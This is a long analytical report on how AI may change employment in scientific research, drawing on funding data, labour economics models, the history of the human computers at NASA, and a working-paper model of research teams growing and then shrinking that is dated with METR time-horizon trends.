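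The argument for elastic demand is strongest for companies that profit from their research. A drug company that rejects a project because it would cost $50 million and earn $40 million will accept it if the cost falls to $30 million. It can pay with borrowed money or retained profits, so its budget isn't fixed in advance. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Emerson, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) classes software engineering as work with elastic demand, because organisations keep wanting more software than they can afford to build.

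Emerson and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reach a different conclusion about universities. To judge whether demand in an industry can expand, they look at how much its output has historically responded to prices and at unfilled vacancies, which suggest unmet demand. They treat demand for academic research as limited by institutional funding, and place academic research among the roles where headcount may stay steady while the work changes. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, but its classification here is less optimistic than the Jevons argument.

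### When the budget is fixed

A funder with a fixed budget spends the same amount whatever a project costs, so demand is unit-elastic (*e* = 1). That is why the lab with $900,000 a year, whose only cost was salaries, kept all ten people when its tool was free.

When a grant is fixed, money spent on tools comes out of salaries. A $1 million grant pays ten people at $100,000 each. If the lab spends $200,000 of it on AI tools, it can pay only eight, however many more projects they finish. Keeping all ten would take a $1.2 million grant. Finishing more projects could increase the next grant if the funder rewards the extra results.

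Some labs would lose posts even if the tool cost nothing. If a lab spends 40 percent of its money on reagents and instruments, a tool that halves the staff hours per project lets the same budget pay for 43 percent more projects. Those projects also need 43 percent more reagents, which leaves enough salary money for about seven of every ten current staff. But if an AI subscription replaces a statistics package or an outside contractor that cost as much, the lab keeps its staff.

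The Japanese life-science site BioMed Circus makes the same point in a series for biologists, *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the lives of bioscience researchers?"). It argues that university payrolls and research grants determine the number of posts, so a postdoc who finishes experiments twice as fast does not create more assistant professorships. It also asks whether lab heads whose analysis gets cheaper will keep the same number of postdocs, or hire fewer and buy more reagents.

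Demand for researchers can be high without creating jobs. In a Japanese government survey, academics most often named a shortage of master's and doctoral students as the staffing problem limiting their research, followed by a shortage of postdocs. Yet postdocs in Japan struggle to find permanent posts. Both can be true if labs want more people than they can afford to hire. Making research projects cheaper doesn't solve this unless somebody adds money.

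Funders could also spend less. Castellacci and colleagues warn that if academics show that AI can do a substantial share of research tasks, policymakers may cut research budgets, which have less political protection than health or defence. Demand would then be inelastic, and posts would fall even if the tools were free. Governments could instead see research as a better use of money because each dollar now buys more science. The elasticity of demand for publicly funded research depends partly on political decisions, so past price data can't settle it.

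### Postdoc counts and the funding cuts

The number of junior researchers at American institutions was still rising in autumn 2024, which suggests that AI was not yet eliminating academic research posts on a large scale. *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports a record 69,877 postdocs that year, 6.1 percent more than in 2023. It also reports a record 35,142 researchers with doctorates who were neither faculty nor postdocs. Among the broad fields, only aerospace and industrial engineering lost postdocs.

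Postdoc numbers rose by 11 percent between autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and autumn 2024. This is some evidence against rapid displacement but little evidence that AI created the posts, because numbers had dropped during the pandemic and in 2024 were only 5 percent above their 2019 level. The AI models of 2024 were also much weaker than those labs use now.

Posts and training places became scarcer in parts of American science in 2025. The Association of American Medical Colleges reported that more than a dozen universities announced hiring freezes that March. A doctoral programme at the University of Southern California that usually accepts 15 students, in the hope that 10 will enrol, accepted six. STAT, a medical news outlet, surveyed nearly 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research. More than a quarter of them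 had laid off members of their labs, according to Developments Today's *The Scale of Disruption*.

These reports attribute the losses to federal funding cuts, and the timing supports them. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) report in *Before the Exodus?* that the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. At the National Cancer Institute, the share of applications that won funding fell from about one in ten to one in twenty-five.

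The NIH also changed its accounting in a way that can reduce posts without reducing the budget. It used to pay many grants year by year, but under "forward funding" it pays the whole sum at the start, so a four-year grant worth $500,000 a year takes $2 million from this year's budget instead of $500,000. The same budget then starts fewer grants, and the money set aside for later years can't pay anybody now. Total NIH spending had nearly caught up by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but with about 3,500 fewer grants than the average of the previous decade. The number of researchers winning an R01, the NIH's main grant for individual projects, fell 24 percent in a year, from 7,720 to 5,885, according to BioMed Circus.

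So even the NIH budget can't serve as a simple control for funding. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) reports experts' view that the agency's steady total hides deeper disruption. An analyst who saw a steady budget and fewer postdocs might conclude that labs were spending their salary money on AI, when forward funding had delayed that money.

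The cuts also affect how many people want research posts. Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine soon after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. If the others leave, the number of postdocs will fall even in labs with money to hire. These were stated intentions, though, and some of those people will have stayed.

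The disruption continued into 2026. In the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026), almost 1,000 ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists reported for the second year that cuts, or the threat of them, had led to the loss of jobs and training places. The survey went to tens of thousands of people, and those who had lost something were probably more likely to reply. However, Wosen reports in *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil* that enrolment in these programmes rose in autumn 2025. Chevelle Newsome, president of the Council of Graduate Schools, expects the autumn 2026 figures to be the first to reflect a full year of the new policies.

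Those figures will still combine the effects of AI and the cuts, because both arrived in the same years and affect junior researchers first. A more informative comparison would be between labs that do mostly computation and labs that do mostly bench work, all with the same funder and similar losses of grant money. If AI is reducing the number of posts, the computational labs should have lost more posts.

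## The case that automation creates new research roles

A lab that can't get funding for more projects could still keep its staff if AI creates enough new work within each project. People have to decide which of an AI system's hypotheses to test, prepare its training data and check its output for errors. Economies have created new work like this many times before, but in recent decades it has offset less of the work lost to automation.

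### A moving range of tasks

The standard model of this process comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo. It treats production as a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. Machines do every task below a threshold, and people do the rest. Automation raises the threshold. New tasks enter at the top, where people have the greatest advantage, and replace the same number of old tasks at the bottom.

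Suppose a research project has 100 tasks, each of which takes 1 percent of a $1 million budget. Machines do the 30 simplest and people do the other 70, so $700,000 goes to wages. Then a tool takes over ten more tasks. People now do 60, and wages fall to $600,000 unless the budget grows to about $1.17 million, which would keep them at $700,000. Ten new, more complex tasks then appear for people to do, such as testing the tool on problems with known answers. The ten simplest tasks, which machines already did, are no longer needed. People again do 70 of the 100 tasks, and wages return to $700,000 on the original budget.

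In the model's notation, the tasks run from *N* − 1 to *N*, the threshold is *I*, and labour's share of spending in this simple case is *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I* and new tasks raise *N*, so labour's share holds steady if both rise at the same rate. But the wage bill can recover even if the number of posts does not. If the ten new tasks need specialists who earn twice as much, half as many people will do them. The model also assumes that people will do the new tasks.

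In an earlier version of the model, from 2018, new tasks keep coming because automation makes labour cheap relative to machines. Inventors then have more to gain from ideas that use labour, and less from automating further. If this worked quickly, displacement would correct itself.

Nobody records the day a task appears or disappears, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both effects from the share of each American industry's value that goes to workers. They first take out the part of any change that wages and the cost of capital can explain. If what remains fell over a five-year window, they count the fall as displacement, and if it rose, they count the rise as new tasks. Their estimates show how much each effect changed the demand for labour, measured by total wages:

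| Period | Displacement, per year | New tasks, per year | Net, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

In the first forty years, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement. In the next thirty, they offset only half of it, and the net loss was about 10 percent of total wages. Total wages still grew because productivity did, though more slowly than before. The second period gives reason to doubt that new roles will make up for displacement, since it covers the spread of personal computers and the internet, which created many new jobs. Thirty years was also too short for the self-correction to appear.

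The estimates can be too low or too high. When an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the estimates include only the net change, so both effects are probably larger than the table shows. Other things that lower labour's share, such as moving work abroad, can be counted as displacement. The figures also cover whole industries, so research could have done better or worse.

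### Dating job titles

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) identifies new work in the United States more directly, through new job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau staff match each description to an index of tens of thousands of titles. When staff keep meeting a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Comparing successive editions of the index dates each new title to within a decade or so. "Engineer computer application" entered in the 1970 edition, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

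Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that entered the Census Bureau's index of occupations after 1940. They put the share at 74 percent among professionals, the group that includes most scientists, and 46 percent in production work. The Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of workers under each title, so the researchers assume that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assign 5 percent of its workers to new titles.

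Two years later, the same economists checked the method in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), using confidential survey records from 2011 to 2023 that contain workers' own descriptions of their jobs. They found that 18.3 percent of workers held job titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three.

The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high. If the method overestimated by the same proportion over the longer period, the true share would be about a third. But that correction may be too large, because job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had time to attract workers, and the direct count classifies doubtful cases as old work. For technicians, who do much of the hands-on work in research, the two methods give almost the same result.

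### Which inventions bring new work

*New Frontiers* also examined where the new titles came from, by comparing the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of each occupation. A patent that resembles the tasks workers perform counts as automation, because it probably does some of their work. A patent that resembles an occupation's titles, which indicate what it produces, counts as augmentation, because it probably improves that product or adds to it. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians. (Anthropic's usage logs apply the word "augmentation" to something else, the way a person works with a chatbot.)

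Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference to new titles once Autor and colleagues allowed for augmentation. Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Since 1980 the damage from automation has worsened, while the gains from augmentation have not grown to match.

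A growing occupation might attract both inventors and new job titles, which would make the inventions look more important than they were. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, reasoning that nobody can predict exactly when a breakthrough will come. The inventions that followed from those breakthroughs had the same effects, so the inventions probably did cause the changes.

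These results suggest that a tool adds new job titles to a research occupation when it lets researchers produce something they could not produce before, but not when it only does their existing tasks faster. Between 1980 and 2018, operations researchers were more exposed to augmentation than to automation, while radiology technicians were more exposed to automation.

One invention can also have opposite effects on two groups of workers. The patents of the 2010s that augmented computer scientists most often automated the work of technicians or clerical staff. One of them, a system for storing confidential information, extended what computer scientists could offer and took over work from billing clerks. A research institute that buys an AI system may likewise need more computer scientists and fewer technicians.

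New roles also depend on demand. When Chinese imports cut demand for an occupation's output, new job titles appeared more slowly in that occupation than in others with similar exposure to augmentation. Cuts to science budgets could slow the arrival of new research roles in the same way, so the case that automation creates these roles depends partly on how much research funders want.

### The human computers

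Research has already been through one full cycle of automation. In 1935 the Langley laboratory in Virginia, part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, which became NASA in 1958), set up a pool of five women with the job title "computer" to do calculations by hand. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the arrival of one of them, Virginia Tucker, a former high school teacher with a mathematics degree. Hundreds more women followed over the next thirty years, and most of them had degrees too.

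The pool existed to take work off engineers. According to NASA, the women processed data from wind tunnels and test flights, and by 1942 the laboratory could not do without them. During the Second World War, Langley also began to recruit Black women with college degrees. *NASA's real 'Hidden Figures'* recounts that segregation rules put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. Dorothy Vaughan joined in 1943 and became head of the section in 1949, making her the first African American manager at NACA.

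In the 1950s electronic machines began to do the calculations, and demand for human computers fell. Vaughan moved to a new division that ran the machines and became an expert in FORTRAN, a programming language for scientific work, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. She stayed until 1971 but never got another management post at Langley, though she wanted one, so even the best-known success of the transition involved a loss of rank.

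At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, programming went to women partly because most of the male engineers distrusted the new machines and dismissed programming as "women's work", as Holland relates in an article for the History channel's website. The men handed the IBM computers to the women who had been doing the calculations, and those women became the laboratory's first programmers. Being on the staff helped women get the new jobs. Barbara Paulson, who plotted satellite data by hand, left to have a daughter and returned in 1961 thanks to an unofficial system of unpaid leave run by her supervisor, Helen Ling.

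Other computers became engineers, but with little help from their employers. Many of the women took extra training and had to prove themselves and find their own openings, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Christine Darden, who joined the Langley pool in 1967 as one of its last recruits, later became an engineer there. Some women were still doing computing work at Langley in the 1980s, and NASA credits that work with freeing engineers for more urgent matters.

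We can't tell from these careers what share of the hundreds of computers made the move, because historians write about the women who became programmers or managers, and those who left when their sections closed are much harder to trace. The conditions were also unusually good. The computers already had the mathematics that programming required, their own employer was buying the machines, and NASA's budget rose steeply in the early 1960s. It is not enough on its own for the employer to buy the machines. AT&T also bought the machines that displaced its telephone operators, and a year later it had re-employed fewer than a quarter of those in the government survey.

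Astronomers had employed women as computers before 1935, but the job was new at the Langley laboratory, which created it by separating the calculations from the engineering. It lasted for about a working lifetime. Nobody has a good reason to think that the specialised roles AI creates now will last as long.

### Roles that AI has added so far

The clearest evidence of AI adding a role inside laboratories concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Cavalli of academic labs that were already working on protein prediction when the first version of AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Labs run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists, presumably because they knew their proteins well but lacked people who could adapt the new methods.

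Cavalli's finding is stronger evidence about who gets hired than about how many people are hired in total. A lab on a fixed grant that hires a computer scientist may hire one fewer biologist. The finding also concerns a single, specialised tool. A chatbot that writes working code for a biologist could reduce the need for a computer scientist, although a later, much better version of AlphaFold has so far left the amount of experimental work almost unchanged.

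Labs may have a growing reason to hire scientists with AI expertise. In *AI in Science* (a different work from the scientists' survey of the same title), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model a workforce of "ordinary" and AI-expert scientists. In their model, each improvement in AI raises scientific output by more when a larger share of the scientists are experts. The result is theoretical and leaves open whether the experts will be new recruits or existing staff who retrain.

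The trade-press article *5 R&D jobs that may be lost to AI* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) also proposes five new jobs. They include data curators, who keep the datasets that models learn from clean and correctly labelled; AI auditors, who check that AI-generated findings are reproducible; and designers of synthetic data, who make artificial datasets for rare events that produce too little real data. The article gives no figures for how many people work in any of these jobs.

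The tools are also creating work. An evaluation is a set of test problems with a way of marking the answers, and someone who knows the field must write the problems and decide what counts as correct. Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments scheduled by software, need people to write protocols, calibrate instruments and deal with breakdowns. Anthropic's employees have started building tools to monitor their AI agents, but as part of their existing jobs.

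US occupational statistics have no separate category for evaluation writers, AI auditors or automated-laboratory staff, so there is no official count of them. A person who checks AI output for a drug company could be counted as a statistician, a software tester or a biologist. The census index isn't yet a substitute, because the records that Autor and colleagues (2026) used include no titles added after 2018.

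Data scientist is one recent research role that does appear in official statistics. Autor and Thompson point out that US statistical agencies did not recognise the title before 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 246,000 data scientists in 2024. Many of them would previously have called themselves statisticians or analysts. The role owes more to cheap data storage and earlier machine learning than to chatbots, but it shows that a research occupation can become large within a few years of being officially recognised.

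Surveys of workers suggest that generative AI had created little new work by 2024. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12 percent of whom used generative AI at work. He compared countries that had adopted the tools at different speeds and found no detectable effect on whether workers gained or lost tasks. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when the tools were far weaker and far less widely used.

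Henseke also cites Danish research in which about 8 percent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17 percent in workplaces that actively promoted AI. This gives some support to the view that automation creates new roles, since employers' efforts seem to create new work. But employers who promote AI may have been reorganising anyway, and a task is much smaller than a post. If 8 percent of a research institute's staff each gained a new task that took two hours a week, the new work would take up 0.4 percent of the institute's working time, equivalent to four full-time posts in a staff of a thousand.

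### New names for old jobs

Some new titles describe existing jobs. Rock-Torcivia lists simulation engineers among the jobs at risk and "computational discovery engineer" among the new ones, but suggests that simulation engineers may end up doing similar work to the new role. If they do, the new title won't change the number of people employed.

Autor and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from the count in *New Frontiers* by checking the new titles by computer and by hand and removing rewordings. They rejected "Software applications developer", for example, because "Software developer" was already in the index. Titles tend to enter the index late, though. The Wright brothers each told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the next one that they were inventors of aeroplanes, but "Airplane designer" only entered the index in 1950. A new title therefore shows roughly when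 a speciality became common. That date is more useful for studying employment, because a speciality with only a few workers hardly affects the labour market.

Pay differences are further evidence that new job titles are more than labels. Autor and colleagues (2026) compared workers of similar age and education in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. Those in new titles earned about 1.8 percent more, and those in new titles linked to technology about 3.8 percent more. Employers may give the newest titles to people they would have paid well anyway. But in records that follow individuals from 1940 to 1950, people who had previously done new work earned more than others even after accounting for whether they still did it, which suggests they had learned something valuable.

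The pay advantage of new job titles is modest and seems to fade. Workers in titles that appeared between 2000 and 2018 earned about 4.7 percent more than workers in titles from before 1970. The gap was 1.6 percent for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and there was none for titles from the 1970s. The advantage probably fades because more people learn the skill and it stops being scarce, though newer specialities may instead be better paid from the start. Somebody who trains as an evaluation specialist in 2026 may have a pay advantage for a decade or two.

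### Who gets the new roles

New roles can keep the national number of research jobs steady without helping the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson write that new expertise "typically benefits different workers" from those whose expertise has become obsolete. For instance, displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

Data on individual workers support this. Within the same detailed occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people who stopped at high school, a large gap given that the average is 18.3 percent. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold a new title, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. New work is more common in cities. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new titles worked in production or clerical jobs, in the middle of the pay range, whereas now more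 than four in ten are in professional or managerial jobs, at the top.

Doctoral students and postdocs are young, educated and mostly live in cities or university towns, so they resemble the people who have usually moved into new work, whereas experienced technicians without degrees do not. This pattern is more hopeful for junior researchers than *Nature*'s interviews, in which the coding and analysis that labs no longer needed was mostly junior work. But the young people in these data all have jobs, and new roles don't help graduates whom nobody hires to learn them.

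Location makes the mismatch worse. Autor and colleagues (2026) traced some of the new work of the 1940s to wartime factories, which created demand in particular places. If a small-town university stops employing research programmers while a company in a distant city advertises for people to test AI models, the total number of jobs may not change, but a programmer with a family and a mortgage in the town may leave research.

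### When automation raises pay and cuts posts

A research job can also keep its title and gain more interesting work while employing fewer people. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why by assuming that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't, and that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who is qualified.

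If a machine takes over the difficult tasks in a job, more people qualify for it, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Between 1980 and 2018, employment rose and pay fell for American inventory clerks, while the reverse happened for accounting clerks.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson measured difficulty by vocabulary, so that the scores didn't depend on their own opinion of each job. A task probably takes specialised knowledge if its description contains rare words that belong to one field, such as engineering or ornithology. They scored official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. Pay generally rose and employment fell in occupations that came to require more expertise, and the reverse happened in those that came to require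 less.

The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank. A new task can therefore have opposing effects on employment. If every research assistant has to audit the statistics an AI system produces, a lab has more work for them, which tends to increase the number of posts. But assistants who can't follow the statistics no longer qualify, which tends to reduce the number employed.

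The same tool can also have opposite effects on two people in one lab, because a task that is easy in one job may be the expert part of another. A computational postdoc who stops writing routine code keeps the harder work of designing the analysis, so Autor and Thompson's framework predicts better pay and fewer such posts. A research programmer whose main skill was writing that code loses the expert part of the job. If some work remains, such as running the tool and keeping the files in order, a biologist who never learned to program could do it, and the framework predicts more people in the job at lower pay. The framework doesn't apply if the tool takes over the whole job.

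In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Each clerk may have done more work while employers wanted only a limited amount of accounting. They rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1. Demand for research must also be this elastic if cheaper research is to add jobs. If it is less elastic, the posts that disappear will include some that qualified people could have filled.

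Universities also set much of their pay through fixed scales and stipends, which adjust slowly when skills are scarce. If an academic lab post comes to require different skills, this may therefore affect who gets hired well before it affects what they earn.

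## A model in which research teams grow and then shrink

Those who expect fewer research posts and those who expect more could both be right, at different times. In the model in Fourie's working paper *AI and the Research Team* (August 2026), AI first makes a laboratory bigger, but later leaves only the leader if it takes over almost all of the work. Fourie wanted to reconcile two observations. Scientists who use AI tend to work in larger teams, yet in mathematics one person directing AI can now finish work that used to take collaborators. In January 2026 a language-model system produced a computer-checkable proof that resolved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the volunteers who keep a public list of these problems have recorded dozens that AI fully resolved.

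### Judgment and execution

A laboratory in the model has one leader, who supplies all the judgment. The rest of the work is execution, and it can come from the other members of the lab or from AI. The lab's output is

output = J^(1 − b) × X^b

where *J* is the leader's judgment, *X* is the amount of execution, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to execution. (Fourie writes it as β.) If *b* is 0.6, 10 percent more execution produces about 6 percent more output. The return diminishes because the leader has a limited amount of attention, and each extra piece of work gets less of it.

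Execution consists of many tasks. A share *h* of them always needs a person, however good the software becomes, because somebody has to handle the samples, for example. The rest are codifiable. Coverage, *s*, is the share of all execution tasks that AI actually does, so it can never exceed 1 − *h*. If a person doing a task costs 1 and AI doing it costs *r*, a unit of execution costs

unit cost = 1 − (1 − r) × s

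With AI at a tenth of the human cost (*r* = 0.1) and half the tasks covered, the unit cost is 0.55.

### Why the team grows first

A lab keeps adding execution as long as the extra output is worth more than it costs. Extra output becomes less valuable as *X* grows, in proportion to 1 ÷ X^(1 − b). The lab therefore stops where that value equals the unit cost, which gives

scale = a constant ÷ (unit cost)^(1/(1 − b))

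"Scale" here means the amount of execution the lab takes on. When *b* is 0.6, the exponent is 2.5, so a cut in the unit cost from 1 to 0.55 raises the scale about 4.5 times. People do the tasks that AI doesn't cover:

members = scale × (1 − s)

At half coverage, the lab does 4.5 times as much work and people do half of it, so it needs about 2.2 times as many members. The table shows a lab where every task is codifiable (*h* = 0) and compares Fourie's model with two other assumptions about how much work the lab takes on. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

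| Coverage | Scale in Fourie's model | Members in Fourie's model | Members, fixed budget | Members, fixed amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lab with ten members and a leader would grow to 22 members, then 65, then fall back to 25 and finally to none. The decline comes late because automating the last few tasks reduces headcount far more than it reduces cost. When coverage rises from zero to 1 percent, people lose 1 percent of the tasks but the lab takes on 2.3 percent more work, so the team grows. When coverage rises from 98 to 99 percent, people lose half of their remaining tasks. Unit cost falls by only about 8 percent, and the lab takes on 22 percent more work, which is far too little to keep everybody.

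The team peaks where the two effects cancel. For a small rise in coverage, the scale grows at the rate (1 − r) ÷ [(1 − b) × unit cost], and the share of tasks left to people shrinks at the rate 1 ÷ (1 − s). Setting these equal and solving for *s* gives the coverage at the peak:

s* = (b − r) ÷ (b × (1 − r))

With *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.54, or about 93 percent. If *r* is at least as large as *b*, the team shrinks from the start, because a tool that costs nearly as much as the people it replaces saves too little money to fund enough extra work. The $80,000 tool in the ten-person lab replaced $90,000 worth of hours, so its *r* was 0.89.

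On a fixed budget, a lab can expand its research only by as much as the unit cost falls, and part of the money goes to AI. AI takes 9 percent of the budget at half coverage and more than half at 93 percent coverage. The team therefore has no growth stage, and the same technology that multiplies another lab's staff by 6.5 cuts this lab's by more than half.

The last column assumes that nobody wants more research than before, so the team shrinks exactly as fast as AI takes over its tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also fixes the amount of work, and calculates the team size that finishes a large job fastest when each extra person adds coordination. Without AI the fastest team has 100 people. With agents that cut the work to a tenth of the effort, it has 18 and finishes in a little over half the time. Better agents always shrink the fastest team in that model, because there is no extra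 work for the people they free.

### What a few human tasks do to the result

Teams eventually shrink only if nearly every task can be codified. If the share of a field's tasks that only people can do, *h*, is larger than 1 − s*, AI never reaches the coverage s* at which teams start to shrink. Its teams grow until AI does everything it can do, and then stay at that size. With *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the threshold for *h* is 7.4 percent. If a fifth of a lab's tasks always needed a person, the lab would grow to 4.8 times its original membership.

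Labs in fields below the threshold shrink after the peak, but often not by much. If 5 percent of tasks need a person, membership peaks at 6.5 times the starting level and settles at 6.2. A lab ends up with fewer members than it had before AI only if *h* is below about a third of one percent. With these values, Fourie's model therefore predicts a higher headcount than a story of growth followed by decline suggests. A lab shrinks to its leader alone only in the limit where no task needs a second person.

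Fourie keeps the price of AI constant as AI improves, but the price could fall. If *r* dropped from 0.1 to 0.02, the peak would move from 93 to almost 99 percent coverage, and the threshold for *h* would drop from 7.4 to 1.4 percent. In Fourie's appendix, a steep enough fall in price can produce more than one peak, so a single rise and fall is assured only if the price stays constant.

Fourie cites a related model by Ide and Talamàs (2025), in which workers pass problems they can't solve up to more knowledgeable colleagues. In that model the order is reversed, with basic AI shrinking firms and advanced AI enlarging them, so the sequence in Fourie's model isn't a general law about AI and organisations.

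### What the model assumes about money and people

The exponent 1/(1 − *b*) is the elasticity of demand for execution, and the case for more research jobs depends on it. Since *b* lies between 0 and 1, this elasticity is always above 1, so Fourie rules out inelastic demand by assumption. He considers values of *b* from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible, which give elasticities from about 1.7 to 5. Bessen's elasticity estimates for cotton, steel and cars began in or above this range and ended below 0.2.

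Someone also has to pay for the growth. In the worked example, the lab spends 15 times as much on execution at the peak as it did at the start, even though each unit costs a sixth as much. Its output also rises 15 times, and the model values every unit of output as highly as the first. A software company with a growing market might come close to that constant value for a while, but a number theory group is unlikely to, since no agency will pay it 15 times as much for 15 times as many theorems.

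The height of the peak is also extremely sensitive to *b*. At *b* = 0.4 the team peaks at 1.7 times its original size, and at *b* = 0.8 the formula gives 910 times. The second figure is not a reliable prediction. Fourie forecasts when teams will peak but not how large they will be, which is sensible because coverage at the peak changes much less, from 83 to 97 percent.

Fourie also holds wages constant. If every lab tried to hire six times as many people, salaries would rise long before they succeeded, and labs would grow less. He keeps the number of leaders fixed too, which matters a good deal for total employment. Suppose AI reduces a lab of eleven to its leader. The other ten keep research jobs only if universities create posts for them as leaders of their own one-person labs. The model describes a single lab, so it can't predict whether that would happen. Fourie adds that people may learn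 judgment by doing execution, in which case automation could eventually reduce the supply of leaders.

Finally, the model contains no new tasks. AI takes over tasks from a fixed list, and checking its output costs the members nothing.

### Dating the peak

To turn coverage into a date, Fourie uses measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Fourie assumes that coverage of codifiable research tasks is

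coverage = time horizon ÷ (time horizon + length of the median research task)

If the median task takes seven hours and the time horizon is also seven hours, AI covers half the tasks. For AI to cover 93 percent, the horizon has to be 12.5 times the median task length, or about 88 hours.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Forty hours corresponds to 85 percent coverage in Fourie's formula. Going from 40 to 88 hours would take slightly more than one doubling, or about four months, so models would reach 88 hours around spring 2027.

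Fourie drew 20,000 random combinations of values, with *b* between 0.4 and 0.8, *r* between 0.05 and 0.20, and the median task between 2 and 24 hours, and refitted the METR trend for each. The median date for the peak of a fully codifiable team is 2027.2, or roughly March 2027, and 90 percent of the draws fall between 2026.4 and 2028.1. This assumes that labs use each new capability immediately. When he adds a delay of six months to two years for labs to adopt the tools, form teams and publish, the median moves to 2028.5, with a range from 2027.4 to 2029.6.

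Errors in METR's figures would not move these dates very far. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the dates by about five months. Fourie's guess about the length of research tasks matters more, because changing it from 2 to 24 hours moves the peak by more than a year.

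A deeper problem is that METR's tasks are mostly software, while Fourie applies the results to research in general. The November update included some work that depends on judgment. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit Fourie's assumption that judgment stays with the leader. But if team members also do work that needs judgment, as a doctoral student does when deciding whether an odd result is a bug, the formula overstates coverage, and the peak will come later or not at all.

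### Whether a peak comes at all

Fourie's model also accounts for how much of AI's potential labs use. He defines effective coverage as the share of codifiable tasks AI could do multiplied by the share of that potential that labs adopt. If AI could do 85 percent of the tasks and a fifth of researchers handed them over, effective coverage would be 17 percent. Of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026, 20 percent regularly used coding agents, and most of the increase had come since late December 2025. Fourie bases the delay in his model on this survey.

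Adoption elsewhere looked similar by the middle of the year. Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that about 17 percent of people at outside organisations who used ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent tool Codex used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. At OpenAI itself, Codex produced 99.8 percent of the text and code that employees generated with the two products. OpenAI presents its own staff as an example of what happens when cost, access and training are mostly not obstacles. The 99.8 percent figure doesn't measure the share of tasks AI does, but it makes very high adoption in other workplaces easier to imagine.

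If adoption stops short of the level a peak requires, teams grow and never shrink. An unadopted task employs people just as a task that needs them does. Fourie's appendix gives the probability of a peak, over his range of values for *b* and *r*, if adoption levels off permanently:

| Long-run adoption | Probability that team size peaks |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 23% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 95% | 79% |
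| 100% | 100% |

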